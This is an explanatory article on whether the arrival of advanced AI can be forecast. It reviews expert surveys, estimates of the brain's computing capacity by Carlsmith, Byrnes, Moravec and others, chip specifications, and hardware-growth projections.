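# Can the arrival of advanced AI be forecast without knowing the capacity of brains and computers?

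## What a forecast of AI timing states and which numbers could support it

Forecasts of AI timing, which researchers often call AI timelines, are estimates of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, usually one comparable to that of people. Some forecasters calculate the date from how much computing a human brain does, how much machines do, and how fast the machines improve. They include the brain because it is the only known system that can do everything people do. But nobody has measured how much computing it does, and these forecasters must also predict how hardware will improve. Other forecasters leave out the brain's computing, the machines' computing, or both, and rely on expert opinion, the history of comparable breakthroughs, or what AI systems have managed so far.

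### A distribution over dates

A usable forecast gives probabilities, by date, for an event that people could recognise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a fairly complete example. In April and May 2026 the institute asked a panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. The event counts as having occurred when more than half of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

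The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes the assumption and gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though medians of separate answers do not multiply exactly. So the year by which these experts think AGI is more likely than not falls somewhat after 2050.

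Most surveys don't collect a full probability distribution from each respondent. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analyst then fits a curve to each person's answers and combines the curves. Both steps require judgement.

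The wording of the event can matter more than anything else in the forecast. The 2023 round of that survey asked about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median year for a 50% chance was 2047. It also asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, and the median was 2116, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The change in wording moved the date by 69 years, although the capacity of brains and computers was the same for both questions.

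### Units of computing

The usual unit for calculating a date from hardware is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format like scientific notation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, describes both brains and chips by their rate in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). This rate is easy to confuse with the total number of operations, which is measured in FLOP. A chip that runs at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and ten thousand such chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, if they never idle. Because these quantities vary so widely, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

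A modern AI system needs computing power both to train it and to run it. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system, as a program repeatedly adjusts it based on data. Running the finished system requires a certain rate of operations, measured in FLOP/s. Training usually takes more computing because it involves running the system many times. For example, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, trained on about five million games. A computer fast enough to run a human-level system might therefore be far too slow to train one.

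An old complaint about hardware-based forecasts is that a fast computer is useless without the right software. Carlsmith points out that training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. A forecast that counts training compute therefore covers some of the difficulty of creating the software, unlike one that counts only running speed.

Researchers also find ways to reach the same level of performance with less training compute, which is called algorithmic progress. If reaching some test score takes 10²⁴ FLOP one year and a quarter of that the next, algorithms have improved fourfold, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new methods is equivalent to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old ones. That adjusted figure is the effective compute. Sarma and colleagues estimate that actual training compute for leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. If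 algorithms also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow twelve- to eighteenfold a year. The forecaster must also assume a compute requirement, which is the amount of effective compute that is enough for the event, and then find the year when supply reaches it.

### The brain and a current chip

The well-known estimate of the number of neurons in the human brain is less certain than its fame suggests, but the uncertainty hardly matters for forecasts of AI timing. BioNumbers, a database of biological quantities, lists 86.1 billion neurons, plus or minus 8.1 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to the brains of four men and calculated that a sample this small only narrows the average to between about 73 and 99 billion. A later count of five elderly women's brains by the same technique supports an average between 61 and 73 billion,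 and nobody has a clear explanation for the difference. The top of the combined range is about 1.6 times the bottom, a fifth of an order of magnitude.

Brain activity is harder to estimate. Neurons send one another electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith uses estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron each second, a lower rate than many other estimates assume. Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals at synapses each second. Researchers disagree about how many FLOP each arrival corresponds to and whether arrivals are the right thing to count, so estimates of the whole brain's capacity differ by many orders of magnitude. The brain uses an estimated 15–25 watts, according to the review *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*.

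For the machine side, a convenient example is the Rubin GPU, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, does many arithmetic operations at once, which suits AI. NVIDIA gives it 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. Its speed depends on how precisely it stores each number. Fewer bits (binary digits) per number make the arithmetic coarser but faster, and "sparse" speeds assume that the chip can skip some of the work because certain entries are zero. These are the peak speeds that NVIDIA lists for one chip:

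| Number format | Peak speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4-bit, dense | 3.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.75 × 10¹⁶ |
| 16-bit, dense | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10¹³ |

The same chip is about 1,500 times faster in its fastest listed number format than in its slowest. AI work mostly uses formats of 16 bits or fewer, among which the fastest is about ten times the slowest, but comparing a brain with a chip still means little until someone specifies the format.

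Arithmetic is also only one of the resources a computer needs. NVIDIA's current product page lists the Rubin GPU with 288 gigabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes a second between memory and processor. (The preliminary datasheet of June 2026 listed 22.) At that bandwidth, the chip can read its whole memory about 67 times a second. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time, and at each step the chip must fetch the model's weights, the numbers set by training. A model that filled the memory and used all of it at each step could therefore take at most about 67 steps a second, however fast the arithmetic. NVIDIA describes this phase as limited by memory. A forecast in FLOP/s alone leaves out this limit, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the focus on FLOP/s is narrow for this reason.

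NVIDIA assumes 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU in its performance comparisons, about 70 to 120 times the power a brain uses. Its *DGX Rubin NVL8*, a complete machine with eight of these GPUs, draws about 24 kilowatts, or 3 kilowatts per GPU including the other components. The difference in power use between GPUs and brains doesn't by itself determine when advanced AI will arrive, because a data centre can draw as much power as its owner can buy and the grid can deliver.

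### Which number is missing

Not knowing the capacity of brains has different consequences for a forecast than not knowing the capacity of computers. The brain number forecasters need is a rate, in FLOP/s, judged sufficient to do what a human brain does. The hardware number covers the speed, cost and number of machines, and how fast these change.

A forecaster who has good hardware figures but doesn't know the brain's capacity can still plot the growth of training compute. The forecaster loses one way to decide how much compute would be enough, but can look for another, such as estimating how much compute AI needs for its output to be as good as human work on some measure. The research group Epoch AI built a model of this sort, the Direct Approach, which Sarma and colleagues describe as bypassing biological reference points.

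Conversely, if neuroscientists proved that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is sufficient, a forecaster who knew nothing about computers still couldn't derive a date from the discovery. The forecaster would also need to know how much computing power is available now and how fast it is growing.

Forecasters know something about the capacity of computers, because chip makers publish their specifications. NVIDIA's V100, the chip that Carlsmith used as a yardstick in 2020, reached up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and a Rubin GPU reaches 40 times that in 16-bit arithmetic. It is less certain how fast the chips of 2035 will be, and how much money and electricity will be available to buy and run them. AI companies also keep many of their current training methods and inputs secret. Still, engineers know the speed of a current chip in a given number format much more precisely than anyone knows the brain's capacity.

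A forecaster can also plot AI performance over time or ask people for a date, without estimating the capacity of brains or computers. This avoids disputes about neurons, but it doesn't make the forecast independent of hardware, because faster and more plentiful chips may have driven the past gains in performance. If the supply of chips stalled, a line drawn through past results would not predict any resulting slowdown.

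### What counts as being able to forecast

In the most lenient sense, forecasting only means stating a probability, and people can do that without knowing the capacity of brains and computers. The Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel a definition of AGI that contains no FLOP/s figure, and the panellists answered. But a guess would also count as a forecast in this sense.

It is harder to tell whether such a forecast beats ignorance. That takes a stand-in for ignorance, such as an even spread of probability over the rest of the century, and a scoring rule. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. Someone who answers 80% scores 0.04 when the event happens and 0.64 when it does not, so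 confidence without knowledge does worse than always answering 50%. Over many questions, the scores distinguish informed forecasters from overconfident ones. But the arrival of AGI is a single event, and Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate against, so forecasters have to be tested on nearer milestones. For example, the institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. That forecast can be checked soon, but skill at such questions may not carry over to distant and unprecedented ones.

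The most demanding reading requires a forecast precise enough to act on, and how precise that is depends on who is acting. The middle half of the panel's distribution, given that AGI arrives this century, runs from 2039 to 2065. For a government deciding whether to begin work on safety rules, a chance of about one in five by 2039 may be reason enough. A company that must choose the opening year of a factory learns almost nothing from a 26-year window. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. They also want forecasts to be conditional, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare 20% about whether a given policy would change it. The hardware number is useful here, because a model that includes chips and investment can show how the date changes if investment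 halves, whereas pollsters would have to go back to their respondents and ask.

### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can support a forecast of the date, and they depend to different degrees on knowing the capacity of brains and computers. Expert elicitation collects probabilities or dates from people chosen for their knowledge or forecasting record. Base rates place advanced AI in a larger class, such as ambitious research goals, and start from how often members of that class have succeeded. Trend extrapolation extends the measured performance of AI systems as a function of either time or the compute used to build them. Past forecasts provide a check on all of these methods where enough time has passed to compare them with events. Physically motivated estimates calculate the date from measured or estimated quantities of brains and hardware, and those that use the brain depend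 on how well its capacity can be estimated in FLOP/s.

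## Estimates of the brain's computing capacity

Researchers have to infer the brain's computing speed from other evidence. Some start with the computing power a program needs to do the job of a piece of neural tissue, then scale up to the whole brain. Others count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate how many operations each one represents, or work from the brain's energy supply or the communication within it. Published estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ operations per second, but the highest is for simulating individual molecules, not for matching what people can do.

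### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its output to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Moravec took each fibre to report an edge or some movement in its own patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions to make one such detection. A computer that matches the retina therefore needs

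10⁶ fibres × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which brings the total to 10¹⁴ instructions per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but the difference is probably small beside the other uncertainties.

Moravec's estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He acknowledged that this is probably too few to simulate a neuron. The estimate is for efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at a time, rather than simulating each one.

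Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at a speed equivalent to 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain works on chess with an efficiency of about one thirtieth, in which case the two figures would be consistent. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and it could be far lower. The AI safety researcher Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, estimates that a modern program can play superhuman chess with fewer than 50 million adjustable numbers, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. If playing chess that well requires less capacity than an insect's brain has, chess is a poor guide to the capacity of a human brain.

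The retina calculation also has problems. Carlsmith notes that besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to changes in lighting. Newer neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells would need about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure, though they may do much more arithmetic than the task requires.

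It is also unclear how to scale an estimate for the retina up to the whole brain. By Moravec's own counts, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Carlsmith gets factors from 10³ to 10⁶, depending on whether the scaling is by volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Applying these factors to Moravec's retina figure gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, and applying them to the newer retina figure gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. The retina is also more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience, so it may not be representative.

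Carlsmith repeats the exercise with the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. The image-classification network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's middle guesses are that the network would need 100 times more computing to classify images as well as people do, which raises the figure to 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this sort of task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity. The visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, so 1% of it is 0.01–0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by this share gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses give anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", but only fairly extreme guesses put the answer well above 10¹⁷, which is weak evidence against very large numbers.

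### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith's (2020) full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives most weight to the "mechanistic method", which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to do what the brain does. The hard part is deciding what to leave out. Many chemical processes take place inside a cell, but they affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduced those signals for every cell would match the brain's abilities even if it ignored most of the chemistry.

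The calculation begins with the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that arrive at synapses each second. That count assumes a low firing rate, based largely on the brain's energy budget. Lennie (2003) calculated that neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, can sustain an average of about 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates assumed 10 or even 100 spikes per second, which alone makes them one to three orders of magnitude higher.

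Each arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with a single addition, so the low estimate is one FLOP per arrival. The addition needn't be very precise, since most estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at about five bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. The high estimate is 100 FLOP per arrival. Sarpeshkar (2010) allows 40 FLOP for modeling how each synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and the rest is a margin for anything else that a single addition leaves out. One to 100 FLOP per arrival gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

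A model must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, so this might look negligible. But a program may have to update every neuron at every time step, whether or not any spikes have arrived, and the cost then depends on the length of the step and the complexity of the neuron model. Carlsmith gives these examples:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
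|---|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich spiking model | 13 | 1 ms | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 | 0.1 ms | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | about 10⁷ | 1 ms | about 10²¹ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a classic set of equations for the electrical currents that produce a spike. Carlsmith thinks it is more than is needed, and so uses 10¹⁷ as the high estimate for firing as well. Simpler models have predicted much of the spiking of real neurons, but often in tests on cells in a dish, with current injected directly into the cell body. Neuroscientists have no agreed standard for how accurate the predictions must be, because in most of the brain they don't know what a given neuron does.

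Much of the uncertainty about firing concerns dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. Dendrites can combine signals in complicated ways before anything reaches the cell body. Carlsmith uses a toy example to show why this may add little computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a 10-FLOP function uses 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron has ten branches, and each adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120. The argument is weaker if a program has to recompute every branch at every time step but does arithmetic for a synapse only when a spike arrives, because 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could then multiply the total by a similar factor.

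The brain also learns, but nobody knows what rule it uses. In artificial networks trained by the usual method, learning roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. Simpler rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it, may take 3 to 5 FLOP per update. New connections grow too rarely to add much computation. In adult mice, only 3–5% of dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith concludes that learning probably fits within the same 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike, but regards it as one of the largest uncertainties in the method.

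Neurons also communicate in other ways, such as by releasing chemicals that drift to whole groups of cells, and non-neuronal cells called glia send signals too. Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for these signals, because they are generally slower, less precise or less frequent than spikes. For instance, releasing one packet of neuropeptides, a type of signalling molecule, can take several hundred spikes.

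The range for the whole brain therefore stays at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but it depends on how one counts. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, and its total FLOP/s would depend on how many operations each update took. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, most participants favoured a level of detail that would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

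A faithful simulation of even a simple animal would help researchers choose between these estimates. Biologists have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. Better data may not be enough. Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502 microprocessor, an old computer chip that they could observe and manipulate freely. They found interesting patterns, but the methods didn't produce a meaningful description of how the chip processes information.

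### The energy limit

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which physicists call the Landauer limit. It equals kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

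If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith lowers this to about 10²¹ for 8-bit arithmetic and about 10¹⁹ for the multiplier circuits in current chips. The second figure implies that those circuits erase several hundred bits per operation. Sandberg (2016) got a higher limit, 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, by using 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Landauer's formula gives this value with a base-10 logarithm in place of the natural one.

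The calculation gives only an upper limit on how many bits the brain erases. The same limit applies to a 20-watt light bulb, which computes nothing. Much of the brain's energy goes on work that erases no information. For example, Byrnes points out that a nerve fibre spends energy pumping ions so that it can carry spikes, which moves bits without erasing them. Laughlin and colleagues (1998) estimated that synapses and cells use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum. If that ratio held throughout the brain, the limit would fall from 7 × 10²¹ to between 7 × 10¹³ and 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. This is only a rough guide, because their minimum was for observing a bit, not erasing one.

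The limit isn't a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain, either. The brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, and in theory a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing few bits. If the brain works this way, a conventional computer could need more FLOP/s to match it than the number of bits the brain could erase per second. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several of the experts were confident that matching the brain would take far fewer FLOP/s than that.

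### Internal traffic and the overall judgement

A computer's processing units sit idle if data reach them too slowly, so the speed at which the brain moves information may be a clue to how much it computes. Carlsmith reports two estimates based on this idea without endorsing either. The research group AI Impacts treated each spike arrival as one step along a link in a network, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. In a standard test, eight top supercomputers had a capacity of about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each such step per second. The same ratio would give the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The AI researcher Paul Christiano judged the brain's communication to be similar to or worse than that of a single V100 GPU, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. The two estimates therefore differ by at least a factor of 100, although both are based on communication.

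Carlsmith judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is an estimate of what would be enough, which Carlsmith compares to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, spoke to more than 30 experts and found no consensus. The people who agreed to talk may also have leaned towards low numbers.

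### The case for a far larger number

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the brain's computing capacity at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. They start from estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, then add three orders of magnitude because neurons are more complex than simple models of them, and two more because neurons compute more often than they fire.

The argument about complexity rests largely on the deep network in the table above. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained it to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do so accurately. Carlsmith calculates that running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The result depends on how accurate the neuron model is, because the network was not predicting laboratory data, as Allyn-Feuer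 and Sanders say it was. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. They also expected that a more thorough search might find a smaller network for the full model.

Even if predicting a neuron's behaviour did take 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, that wouldn't prove that the neuron does that much useful computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates.

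Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that a synapse would not need its hundreds of proteins if its function were as simple as storing one number. This is a reasonable suspicion, but some of the proteins may be there to maintain and adjust that number, which is a substantial task in itself.

Their other two orders of magnitude come from counting how often a neuron could fire, about 100 times a second, rather than how often it does. A neuron that doesn't fire has still processed its inputs, which is a fair objection to counting operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The objection is weaker against Carlsmith's figures for firing, which already include updating every neuron at least 100 times a second and still reach at most 10¹⁷.

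Most of this disagreement is about biology. Experiments could show what the proteins do, how dendrites combine their inputs in a living animal, and how simple a model can be before its predictions fail. They could also measure the number of synapses and the average firing rate, which together account for a spread of two orders of magnitude in the estimate of spike arrivals.

### The case for a single gaming GPU

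Byrnes thinks Carlsmith's estimates are too cautious. Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ a much better guess than 10¹⁵ for the number of synapses, and prefers a firing rate near 0.1 per second to one near 1. That leaves 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second, and Byrnes allows one FLOP for each.

Byrnes then suggests lowering the estimate by perhaps another factor of 100, because AI developers don't need to simulate neurons. If they understood the brain's learning algorithms, they could write them directly for silicon chips. Byrnes gives the example of multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can multiply them itself, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which is far slower and gives the same answer.

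The Super Nintendo, a games console released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce it perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. But emulators that tolerated small errors had run the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. An estimate of the console's capacity based on the perfect emulator would be a thousand times too high.

Taken literally, the factor of 100 would reduce the requirement to 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s. Byrnes doesn't justify the size of this factor, and settles on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. That is about the speed of the RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU of the time, which Byrnes lists at 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that one PC with this card would be enough to run an AI with the abilities of the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate assumes that people have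 known how to build such a system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient, so the first one might need much more computing power.

No discovery about neurons could settle the size of that last factor, because it depends on what counts as useful computation. Two researchers could agree about every molecule in a synapse and still disagree about how much of its activity a machine would have to reproduce. Moravec had to make the same judgment when he estimated the work of a thousand neurons at a time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for this uncertainty by giving an 80% chance that AGI will need computing within four orders of magnitude of the brain's in either direction. The bottom of that range, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, overlaps with the upper part of Carlsmith's range for neuron signalling.

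### Memory and bandwidth

Carlsmith notes that memory and bandwidth are often tighter limits than FLOP/s, both in brain modelling and in AI. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, storing the strengths of all the synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

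Estimates of how much the brain stores also vary widely. Moravec supposed that each of 10¹⁴ synapses holds about one byte (eight bits), for a total of 100 terabytes. Byrnes argued in 2023 that everything an adult has learned would fit in about 10 gigabytes, 10,000 times less. Byrnes guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of information that language models also store, such as grammar, vocabulary and celebrity gossip. The size of language models suggests that the contents of that tenth might compress to 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold 10¹¹ bits, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate nearly the same amount.

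In June 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader brought up people with extraordinary memories. One of them, Kim Peek, had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, mostly word for word. The text of those books might compress to only about 3 gigabytes, but Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress.

If this is right, the brain has at least 100 times more synapses than bits of learned information. Byrnes suggests this is because the brain combines storage with processing. A computer can store a fact once and use it in a thousand different calculations, whereas the brain may need a thousand synapses to use the same fact in a thousand places. For example, each small patch of the visual cortex probably has to learn separately how to detect edges. Byrnes later added that a learner needs more capacity than it ends up using, because it has to keep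 track of many possibilities that turn out to be false.

Measurement can again settle only part of the question. Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 60 terabytes, close to Moravec's figure. But Byrnes could accept the estimate and still hold that most of this capacity is redundant in an adult, and that a machine could do without it.

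Jacob Cannell agrees with Byrnes about arithmetic but not about memory. Cannell thinks the brain is close to the practical limits of energy efficiency and therefore cannot be doing many more operations per second than a current GPU. But Cannell also thinks a brain-scale system would need about 1,000 GPUs because of the memory it takes up. In a passage Byrnes quotes, Cannell says that GPUs of around 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory. The brain has no such bottleneck, because a synapse both stores information and acts on it. Cannell adds that the same 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 copies of the system at once, so the cost per copy would be much lower than it first appears.

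Cannell also objected that a machine that stored the brain's knowledge in a much smaller space might need more arithmetic to use it. Byrnes replied with a rough comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. One pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes perhaps 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, uses a tenth of that for similar work and takes 0.3 seconds to have a thought, then each thought requires 3 × 10¹² FLOP, ten times as much. On these numbers, the brain doesn't seem to save any arithmetic by storing information so wastefully. However, the comparison equates one pass through GPT-3 with a thought, and Byrnes calls the two only vaguely analogous.

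Whether a gaming GPU would be enough depends on the size of the memory. An RTX 4090 can read about 10¹² bytes per second. If the data fitted on the card, it could read 10 gigabytes 100 times a second and 100 gigabytes ten times a second, but 100 terabytes would take 100 seconds. On newer hardware, the memory estimate can matter even where the FLOP/s estimate no longer does. A Rubin GPU's peak 16-bit speed is four times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and its 288 gigabytes of memory could hold Byrnes's higher figure almost three times over, but it would take about 350 Rubin GPUs to hold Moravec's 10¹⁴ bytes.

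## Forecasts that compare the brain with hardware growth

Turning an estimate of the brain's capacity into a date also requires the price somebody would pay for a machine of that capacity and the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Moravec made this calculation several times from the 1970s onwards. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a much more elaborate version, based on when people could afford to train an advanced system, not just run one.

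### Moravec's projections

Moravec's earliest forecasts gave dates only about ten years away because they assumed a very large budget. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls comparing switching operations in the brain and in electronic circuits in the early 1970s, and arriving at about 10¹² operations per second for the brain. That was a million times the speed of the computers AI researchers then had. But the price of a transistor had fallen from $100 in 1950 to one cent in 1970, and Intel had begun to make whole computers on a chip. Moravec thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could connect a million of these chips in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. In 1978, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* still said the gap could close in ten years. Nobody started such a project, and by the end of the decade Moravec was assuming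 an effort like that of the weapons laboratories and a wait of about 20 years.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec started from the retina instead and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second for the whole brain. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* equates this with ten thousand Cray 2 supercomputers. *Mind Children* projected that, if prices kept falling at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach this speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. The personal computer costs a ten-thousandth as much as the supercomputer, so the price would have to halve about 13 times in some 20 years, or once every 18 months. In 2004, Moravec recalled the target as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030.

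In the 1998 paper, Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold, to 10¹⁴, because he scaled up from the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Reaching the higher figure takes more than three extra doublings of computer speed, or about five years at the earlier pace. But the forecast date hardly changed, because newer data showed prices falling faster. Moravec put the doubling time of computing capacity at two years for the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s.

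Personal computers provided over 100 MIPS in 1997, according to *Power and Presence*, a chapter of Moravec's (1998) book. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings. These would end in 2017 if each took 12 months, in 2027 if each took 18 months, and in 2037 if each took two years. Moravec predicted that home computers would have the necessary power before 2030, which allowed for some slowing from the pace of the late 1990s.

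The forecast date also depends heavily on the assumed price of hardware. By Moravec's estimate, the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power, and their successors would overtake it within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do work any person could do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Grace (2015) questions this price in AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. A $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs 16 cents an hour, and its work could earn several hundred times that. A more realistic price would bring the date forward by a bit over a decade.

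John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser and one of the founders of AI, held that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied that AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because, as computing became far cheaper, researchers moved to cheaper machines, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. When programs got more computing power in the 1990s, they began to read print, transcribe speech and steer vehicles across the country.

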